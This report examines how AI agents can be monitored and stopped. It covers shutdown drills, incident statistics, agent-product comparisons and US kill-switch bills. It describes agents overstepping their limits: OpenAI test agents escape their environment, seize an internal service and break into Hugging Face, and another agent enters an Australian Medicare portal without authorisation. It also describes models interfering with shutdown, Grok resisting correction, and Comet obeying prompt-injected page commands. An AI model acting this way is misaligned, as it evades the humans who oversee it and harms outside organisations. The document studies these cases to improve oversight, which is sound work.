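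Another possible explanation is that many of the tests were never run. Staufer and colleagues note that an agent's risks are hard to evaluate because they depend on its tools, its autonomy and the setting in which it runs. The Index's findings would fit better with small providers often skipping that work than with the other explanations. If security and confidentiality were the main reasons for not publishing, large developers should publish the least, since they have the most valuable secrets and attract the most attackers, but they publish the most. They also have the most staff and money for testing, and some have legal duties to report on their models. None of this proves that a particular small provider has skipped its tests, and the same pattern could arise if small providers test their agents but see no benefit in writing up the results.

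A confidentiality agreement is one way to find out. If the travel-software company shows its results only to the employer, attackers learn nothing and competitors don't see the scaffold. A provider that still refuses can't cite security or trade secrets as its reason, and the employer should assume it will have to test the €600 limit itself before handing over the company card.

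## Checking whether agents can be stopped, and whether they are

An employer that has to test the €600 limit itself should also test whether somebody can stop the agent if the limit fails. Providers disclose more about stop controls than about safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their Index. But they didn't test any of the agents, so the count doesn't show whether the controls work.

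### Stop controls that providers document

Four agents that run autonomously have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Staufer and colleagues don't explain how they classified the other six. Providers may have built stop controls without describing them, so customers may still be able to stop these four. The lack of documentation is still worrying because Breeze, watsonx and n8n can all start a task on a trigger, such as a change in a database, and run it without human involvement.

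A documented stop control may also be hard to use in time. Some enterprise platforms can't stop one agent without stopping all of them, so staff may hesitate until the damage is obvious. Users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, can't easily intervene while the agent is working on a task.

Before anyone can stop an agent, they also have to notice the problem. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live, and ten provide a detailed record of each action. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. An employer that can't see what the travel agent is doing will probably learn about a wrong ticket from the card statement.

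### What a shutdown drill should measure

A stop control can fail when someone needs it. It might leave a payment tool or helper agents running, or the only administrator with permission to use it might be unreachable.

A shutdown drill would reveal these faults. The employer could give the travel agent a test card, start ten refundable bookings and, at a moment nobody has announced, raise an alert and have the person on duty stop the agent. The drill should measure four things:

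| Measure | What to record for the travel agent | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | The time from the alert to the agent's last action | The button works in two seconds, but finding someone allowed to press it takes three hours |
| Actions completed meanwhile | Payments, emails and calendar changes made after the alert | The agent buys four more tickets |
| Copies left running | Helper agents, scheduled tasks and other sessions | A scheduled task starts the same booking again the next morning |
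| State after the halt | Whether the card statement, the airline's records and the employer's database agree | The card shows a €280 payment, but the database has no ticket |

Tests of how quickly an agent can be stopped should start timing at the alert, because people may take longer to decide to press the stop button than the button takes to work. The number of actions the agent completes before it stops matters more than the number of seconds, since one agent might send a single email in a minute and another might send hundreds.

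At least one drill should stop the agent in the middle of a payment, when a clean stop is hardest. The employer should test each control separately, because blocking the card and pausing the run leave different things unfinished. It needs to repeat the drill whenever the provider changes the model, the tools or the permissions. A travel-software company that runs such drills could give its customers the results, which would be much better evidence that the controls work than a statement in the manual.

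An ordinary drill doesn't show whether an agent would work around a stop. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in laboratory tests, but those tests don't show how often this happens in normal use. Perez counted two real cases of resistance: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and xAI's Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept raising a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither was an office agent, and the employer is more likely to have a problem with a forgotten scheduled task.

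### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has also studied how often people or institutions stop AI systems that cause harm. He used records available in May 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. He set aside 80 incidents for developing his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. They first classified whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set beforehand, and decided the disputed cases on agents and physical harm himself.

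Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. That figure includes some systems that were later withdrawn, because Perez counted only interruptions of the harm itself. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but Perez counted the incident as one without a stop.

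In the other 241 incidents, something did interrupt the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The automatic cut-off, which is closest to what people imagine as a kill switch, was the rarest of the five.

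Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. He found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 incidents, someone had a switch or a legal power available and didn't use it. In the other 632, no one had a way to stop the system, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

An AI system may go unstopped because nobody has the authority or the technology to stop it. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Nobody had yet developed a system that could detect such a hazard in time.

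### Why the result reverses for agents

Perez classified 120 incidents as involving agentic systems, and something stopped 32% of them, compared with 20% of all incidents. He can't tell whether the rate is higher because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Some press accounts apply his "four in five" to AI agents, but neither of the two results close to that figure is specific to agents. One is the share of all incidents without a stop, and the other is the share of absent stops for which legal authority was missing.

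The agentic incidents also differ in what was missing. In 35 of them, a stop was possible but absent. Of those, 30 lacked the technology to stop the system and only five lacked legal authority. Applying the overall result to agents would therefore wrongly suggest that stopping them mainly requires new legal powers.

Even this corrected result is weak evidence about office agents. Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and the 30 cases with missing technology involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Stopping a car safely before a collision is a different problem from blocking a payment card, and six cases are too few to show what software agents usually lack.

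By Perez's figures, 38 of the 120 agentic systems were stopped, so 82 were not. No stop was available in 35 of those cases, but in the other 47 somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. Those 47 make up 57% of the agentic incidents in which the system wasn't stopped, compared with 35% for incidents of all kinds. The most common failure with agentic systems may therefore be that people don't use the stop they have, which a drill can help to correct.

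These numbers are uncertain because they depend on how Perez and the two models classified each case. Before he resolved their disagreements, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They were also less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. He is the study's only author, and he had not registered the breakdown by autonomy in advance.

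The database also contains only reported incidents. If the employer blocks a card before the travel agent spends anything, journalists are unlikely to hear about it, so the true share of dangerous situations that someone stops is probably higher than 20%. Perez points out that the database includes some near harms, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

One of his coding rules raises the share of cases that lack legal authority. He classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps because he thought the main problem was the lack of a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher could classify many of these cases as technical gaps. The rule makes the figure of 506 less certain, but it doesn't explain the result for agentic systems, where most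 gaps were technical.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident data ends in May 2026. Two later incidents, both involving OpenAI's agents, show more closely how people detect and stop an agent. The better known is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking skills. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

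| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a test run, but the on-call team advises that stopping the run isn't required. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
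| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert about its test environment. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a remaining version of the model. |

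On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, knew which test had caused it and had people who could stop the run, but nobody decided to stop it. The mistake is easier to see afterwards, since suspicious network activity during a test of hacking skills can look like the test working as intended. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the agents' communication with each other mattered, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

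The restart on 7 July was a second missed opportunity. OpenAI had restricted how agents could use the internal service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The next day, agents reached the public internet through the same service, using a weakness OpenAI hadn't known about. A rule on when operation may resume could have required OpenAI to understand what the agents had been doing, as well as fix the weaknesses they had used.

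Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff removed the intruder, replaced stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so they ran an openly available model on their own computers. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

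Removing the agents from Hugging Face's systems didn't stop them at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents were still gaining further access inside OpenAI's research environment. Perez describes this difficulty, where a halt in one place leaves work running in another. Hugging Face could protect itself but couldn't switch off agents whose owner it didn't know.

It took another week to find the owner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies began to realise that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next, so most of the delay came from working out what had happened.

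Completing the shutdown took longer than ordering it. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of internal models, but six days later it found another version in light use. A drill that counts the copies still running is meant to find versions that were missed. Anthropic's task was simpler when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because it only had to cut off its customers' access.

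No AI law in force in California or the EU expressly required OpenAI to halt the tests on 27 June. California's SB 53 may have required a report, but any report would have gone to the state in confidence, and the law imposed no duty to tell Hugging Face. Hugging Face learned that the agents were OpenAI's because OpenAI investigated and chose to call.

It is less clear how far the case applies to products on sale, because OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI says that adding ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but it made that measurement itself, after the incident. The case is better evidence of how people respond to alerts than of what the travel agent might do.

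Outside checks of that response are limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision on 27 June not to stop the run and the shutdown after 20 July, so the main source for both is OpenAI's own account.

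### The Medicare statistics portal

The second incident began earlier but came to light later. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

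Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. In Australian time, they give the following intervals:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's internal record | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 10 September | At least 29 days |
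| OpenAI's email | Agency staff see it, 11 September | About 36 hours |
| OpenAI's email | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | 5½ days |
| OpenAI's email | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it, 19 September | 9 days |

There is no sign that anyone noticed the access while it was happening, let alone stopped it. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. Taking the portal offline 88 days after the access could prevent a repeat, but was too late to interrupt the agent.

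Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in the United States, to OpenAI's email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". He also objected that the notice went to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the access and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". That explains the wait from August to September, but not why its monitoring missed the access in June.

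The Australian side was slow too. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and rated the incident "low" in impact. When the minister's office asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of information security replied that it hadn't, because the first priority had been to verify and contain the problem. The day before, he had written that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. Telling an authority about an incident therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will learn of it soon.

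On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. It includes a "Slow Track" for cases that affect another organisation, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Waiting makes sense because publicity could help attackers before the other organisation has fixed the weakness. But the policy is voluntary and leaves the timing largely to OpenAI.

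No Australian rule appears to have required OpenAI to report the access. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade report, says companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, and a briefing for the responsible minister found no regulatory implications.

It is unclear whether the access itself was illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that it broke no current law. But the same article reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not determined whether the access was lawful. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The government hasn't released the findings of its review, according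 to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), though it has accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If Australia had applied California's ordinary limit of 15 days after discovery to incidents of this kind, the period would have run from 12 August, and OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the agent would still have entered the portal unnoticed in June, and the deadline would not have started until OpenAI found the access in its records. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the agency, could have given anyone a chance to stop the agent while it was still working.

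## Worked example: three agents checked against the rules

A buyer checking a real agent has to work out who controls each layer, which legal duties apply, what the company has promised, which tests it has published and who can stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues wrote case studies of three agents that suit this check because control is divided differently in each. OpenAI made both ChatGPT Agent and the model it runs on. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses configure their own agents.

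The case studies date from December 2025, and the products have changed since then, so the check has to start with what each company sells now.

### ChatGPT Agent and its replacement

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT Agent. A notice at the top of its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. Older text below the notice still describes agent mode as "currently available" on paid plans, so a buyer who misses the notice could assess a withdrawn product.

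OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6, on 9 July. The agent can work on a project for hours, use a company's email and calendars, and repeat tasks on a schedule. It does many website tasks in a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI controls the model, the scaffold and that computer, while the customer decides which accounts to connect.

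The legal check is simpler when one company makes both the model and the agent. In the EU, the AI Office supervises both, and OpenAI has to meet the general-purpose model duties and the transparency duties. In the United States, OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer, so California's SB 53 already applies to it, and the New York and Illinois laws will apply later. The EU's high-risk duties, once they start, would cover ChatGPT Work only if it were intended for a listed use such as recruitment.

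OpenAI's voluntary commitments include its Preparedness Framework, the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord. None of these four commits OpenAI to giving customers a way to stop a running agent.

The published safety evidence seems weaker for the new product than for ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent had its own system card, and the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that an outside organisation, SecureBio, tested it for biological risks. That card may have been out of date before the product disappeared, because OpenAI tested a model from the same family as o3, but by December 2025 the Index listed GPT-5.1 among the models available.

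OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Work doesn't mention a system card. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI tests for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, but gives no results. OpenAI has published tests of GPT-5.6, including attacks that arrive through tools, but a buyer can't assume that those tests covered all of ChatGPT Work, including its remote browser, scheduled tasks and connected accounts.

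Users can stop a task, and OpenAI designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it books or pays for anything. The employee in the Copenhagen case could ask for a flight, close her laptop and approve the fare later on her phone. The remote browser keeps working while her laptop is closed, so she may not see it open the wrong site. OpenAI advises users to stop the task if it does, but doesn't explain what happens to a half-finished booking.

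Her employer gets better records than it would have had with ChatGPT Agent, whose compliance logs contained conversations but not individual actions. OpenAI says the logs for ChatGPT Work cover both. Administrators can also restrict sensitive actions and set spending limits, but the spending limits apply to ChatGPT usage and wouldn't stop the agent from buying a €900 fare.

In July, a user complained in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* that ChatGPT Work offered no way to take over the browser. OpenAI now documents a way to do this, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes times when the reviewer couldn't use it, partly because the interface had frozen. Taking over the browser is different from stopping the agent, and an employer would be wise to test both controls before relying on either.

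### Comet

Perplexity launched the Comet browser in July 2025. According to the website Penchan, Comet became free in October 2025 and reached the iPhone in March 2026, and companies can get a version with audit logs and central administration.

Perplexity controls the browser and the agent inside it, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists the underlying model as "unsure". The EU's AI Office supervises Comet if Perplexity developed the model itself, and a national authority does if Perplexity uses another company's model. Perplexity would also be a frontier developer under California law if it had trained a model above the computing threshold. That seems unlikely, since most companies in the Index that aren't major model developers rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If Perplexity hasn't trained such a model, it has to meet the EU's transparency duties but none of the duties in the American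 frontier laws.

Comet acts from the user's computer and logged-in accounts, so a website may not be able to tell the agent from the user. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works like a human assistant, so it needn't follow the rules that websites publish for automated crawlers. The EU's transparency duty doesn't settle this argument, because it protects people who deal with an AI system and doesn't protect websites.

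The Index found no AI safety framework for Comet. The standards it lists are SOC 2, the EU's data-protection law (which is compulsory) and a security standard for payment cards.

The Index also found no safety results from Perplexity or from outside testers. Perplexity has published research on BrowseSafe, its defence against prompt injection, but that isn't a test of Comet as customers use it. The most specific evidence comes from people who attacked the product. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that when Comet summarised a web page, it could mistake commands hidden in the page for the user's instructions, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025).

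The accounts of how to stop Comet seem to conflict. According to the Index's website, the user can pause or stop the agent at any time, but Staufer and colleagues write in their paper that Comet offers no means of involvement during a task. Both can be right if the user can end the task but can't correct it while it runs. In the Copenhagen case, the employee would be able to stop Comet from buying the €900 fare if she noticed in time, but not to tell it to pick a cheaper one and carry on.

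Comet may have improved since the Index described it. The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards* reports that the agent now pauses before logins and purchases, and users can stop it or give it more guidance as it works. Perplexity's current documentation or a short trial with a test account would show whether that description is out of date.

### Breeze

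HubSpot sells software for managing customers, sales and marketing. On 23 July 2026, it opened a public beta of two products for AI agents, Agent Hub and Agent Builder (PPC Land, *HubSpot agent cuts 350 hours a year for Ignite Reading*, 2026; Nicastro, *HubSpot Debuts Agent Hub to Unify AI Agents*, 2026). Agent Builder is the new name for Breeze Studio, where customers used to configure their agents, according to a vendor's blog post (Resolve247, *HubSpot Agent Hub*, 2026). Someone who searches only for the old name could miss the current manuals.

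HubSpot controls the scaffold, but much of each agent's behaviour depends on the customer. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, updated in October, explains how customers write the instructions, choose the actions and decide what data an agent can use. By default, every user in the account can run the agent. When an agent starts automatically, it uses its owner's permissions, according to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*. A junior employee who edits a record could therefore trigger an agent that has a director's access.

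The underlying model is harder to identify. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze supported only OpenAI models. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a security company's profile, lists models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Digital Applied reports that agents built in Breeze Studio moved to GPT-5 in January 2026. All three may have been right at different times. Buyers can look for the current answer in the "model cards" that HubSpot advertises as describing the models it uses.

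Whichever model the agent uses, HubSpot rents it, so the American frontier AI laws apply to the model's supplier. In the EU, HubSpot has transparency duties, and a national authority supervises the agent.

HubSpot's trust page for *Breeze Assistant*, which also covers custom assistants, lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two security checklists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The page contains no test results. NIST's framework calls for a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves, so a buyer has good reason to ask HubSpot how Breeze provides one.

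Staufer and colleagues couldn't find the results of PacketLabs' penetration test, but Adversa AI claims that PacketLabs found a low overall risk but that HubSpot hadn't fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa AI's profile calls for some caution because it gives two different totals, 4.01 and 2.93, for the same risk score. Customers can test their own agents for free in the builder before publishing them.

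Stopping a Breeze agent is the least documented part. The agent inbox shows which runs are in progress or waiting for approval. HubSpot explains how to rename, share, export and refine a run, but not how to cancel one. An administrator must switch on several AI settings before anyone can run agents from the inbox, and switching them off would presumably block new runs for the whole company. HubSpot doesn't say whether this would also stop an agent mid-task.

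Requiring approval before an agent acts reduces the need for an emergency stop. According to Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026), administrators can require a review before an agent changes a customer record, or exempt some changes. Staufer and colleagues found that approval was the default, but agents triggered automatically could run without it. If a company turns off reviews to save time, it loses its best-documented control.

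### The three products compared

The table describes the products on sale on 4 December 2026, in ordinary office use. Each entry covers the duties of the company in the column heading, not those of its model supplier. "Neither" means that the company isn't required to do something and hasn't visibly done it. An asterisk marks an entry that a careful reviewer could dispute.

| Duty or practice | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Comet (Perplexity) | Breeze (HubSpot) |
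|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are dealing with AI (EU) | Required and met | Required and met | Required and met |
| Tell outsiders whom the agent contacts (EU) | Required, not verifiable* | Required, not verifiable* | Required, not verifiable* |
| Mark AI-generated content (EU) | Required, not verifiable* | Required, not verifiable* | Required, not verifiable* |
| Document the model's tests for the AI Office (EU) | Required, not verifiable | Neither* | Neither |
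| Publish a safety framework and model reports (California) | Required and met* | Neither* | Neither |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | Required, not verifiable | Neither* | Neither |
| Publish safety tests of the whole agent | Neither* | Neither | Neither* |
| Let someone stop a running agent | Not required but done* | Not required but done* | Neither* |

ChatGPT Agent would have earned "not required but done" for its published tests.

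The disputed entries turn on the following points:

- The duty towards outsiders covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. A reviewer could argue that an agent emailing a hotel is merely the user's tool, and so owes the hotel's staff nothing. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, but the EU duty to design the system so that people are informed falls on the provider. Each product's stated purpose, read with official guidance on the duty, would help to settle the matter.
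- Someone with a suitable detector could check whether content carries a mark. The European Commission notes that a code of practice on the transparency rules has come out, so a buyer can also ask whether the company has signed it.
- Perplexity's three entries for model duties assume that it rents a model. A statement from Perplexity naming the models and their developers would settle all three.
- OpenAI has published a safety framework and test results for GPT-5.6. A stricter reviewer would accept "met" only after comparing them with California's list of required contents, using the GPT-5.6 system card and whichever framework OpenAI relies on under SB 53.
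- The GPT-5.6 tests included attacks through tools, so a generous reviewer might count them as tests of ChatGPT Work. A description of the scaffold, tools and permissions used in those tests would show whether that is fair.
- The PacketLabs report would show whether the firm tested Breeze's agents or only the platform around them. HubSpot would have to publish the results to change the entry.
- OpenAI and Perplexity get credit for a documented stop, although a reviewer could insist on seeing it work. The record of a shutdown drill would be enough.
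- HubSpot's AI settings might count as a stop if they interrupt agents that are already running. A written answer from HubSpot, or a test, would settle this.

### Breeze as a recruiter

The last column changes if a customer uses Breeze for something else. Suppose the employer in the Copenhagen case advertises a sales job in the EU and receives 300 applications. An employee opens the agent builder, uploads the CVs and writes the instructions.

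If she tells the agent to file each CV under the vacancy named in the applicant's email, it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider could probably record the agent as not high-risk, provided it doesn't profile anyone. If she tells it to rank the applicants and reject the bottom half, it evaluates people for a job, which is a high-risk use under Annex III even if the model, the scaffold and the CVs are the same.

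The high-risk duties don't apply to either version yet, and an agent already in use when those duties start will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The employer may not control when that happens, because HubSpot chooses the model and could replace it without the employer changing the instructions.

Once the duties apply, somebody has to test the ranking agent, document the results and provide a way to stop it. The employer could run the agent on old applications, using the builder's free test runs, and check the rejections for bias. Providing a way to stop it is harder, because the employer can't add a cancel button to HubSpot's software. For that use, the table's last entry for Breeze would change from "neither" to, at best, "required, not verifiable".

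Either the employer or HubSpot could be responsible for all this, depending on how one reads Breeze's intended purpose. HubSpot sells Breeze for marketing, sales and customer service, so the employer arguably changes that purpose by using it for recruitment and becomes the provider under Article 25. But HubSpot also advertises custom agents that "take actions based on your business processes", and hiring is a business process. On that reading, HubSpot could be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The Act supports looking at such wording, because it defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales material.

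The contract is the first place to look. HubSpot's *Customer Terms of Service* incorporate separate terms for particular products, and its *Product Specific Terms* (2026) have a section on AI. If that section clearly forbids customers from turning an agent into a high-risk system, the first reviewer's case is much stronger. A ban would also release HubSpot from Article 25's duty to give the new provider technical documentation. An employer that ignored the ban would have to prove that the agent is safe, without any right under that article to see how HubSpot built it.

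## Judging the proposals for new rules

An employer that gives the Copenhagen agent a company card, or turns Breeze into a recruiter, would benefit from a law that required the agent's provider to disclose its tests and supply a working way to stop the agent. The two leading bills in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would not do that. They apply mainly to companies that train the most powerful models, and they would give officials most of the evidence and all of the stop powers they create. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

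### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill has a cost test and a revenue test. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. California's frontier law also uses a $500 million figure but counts all of a company's revenue, so fewer companies would meet the federal revenue test.

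A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also qualify, but the travel-software company's agent would have to bring in $500 million a year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
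- shut the system down

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. The bill lists four kinds: a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction; it hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage; or the company loses control of it.

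The last of these is much broader than the bill's reputation suggests. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples are serious, such as an AI system gaining access to its own weights, but the definition sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might cover an agent that follows a planted instruction to obtain somebody's passport details. DHS could receive many trivial reports, or companies could decide for themselves which incidents matter enough to report.

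If DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, but would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would not get a shutdown button or direct access to the company's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had finished. DHS would then have to verify this, for example through an inspection.

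The bill also describes milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup system. DHS must consider these for its rules but doesn't have to adopt them.

A company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from DHS within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving it.

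The bill is weaker on what happens after a stop. It doesn't define a safe state, set an end date for an order or specify when the company may resume. Its timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, while DHS's voluntary standards for shutting a system down aren't due until day 180.

### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face break-in

The bill's drafters almost certainly didn't know about the break-in at Hugging Face, although Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes the bill as a response to it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, but the text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the attack. The earlier drafting may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

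Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two problems with applying the bill to the break-in. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the break-in began inside a test. The article also treats the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model.

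The second problem may be less serious than it looks. The bill covers only companies that sell a powerful system, but its definition of the technology doesn't require a release. OpenAI could qualify through the models it sells, and DHS could then argue that the bill also covers OpenAI's internal models. DHS could also settle the point by rule, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of both the company and the technology.

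The testing exclusion is the harder obstacle because the bill does not similarly instruct DHS to update the definition of an incident. DHS could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that agents on the public internet have left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments.

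It makes sense to exclude some test events from mandatory reporting. Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

Even without the exclusion, the bill might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could already have stopped the run on 27 June, but its staff decided not to. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI stopped the tests anyway. A DHS inspection might have been more useful afterwards, since it could have found the version of the model that OpenAI missed until 29 July.

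### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines disclosure duties like those in the state frontier laws with a federal power to stop a model. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives. The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties start when a company has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

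These large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

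The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which goes further than Illinois's compliance audit. The federal standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose because a model with large enough expected benefits could pass while still being quite dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty fits the Hugging Face case better than existing state law does. California, New York and Illinois count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Act drops that condition, and its testing exclusion applies only to incidents of deception. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that 700 agents attacking another company were under control.

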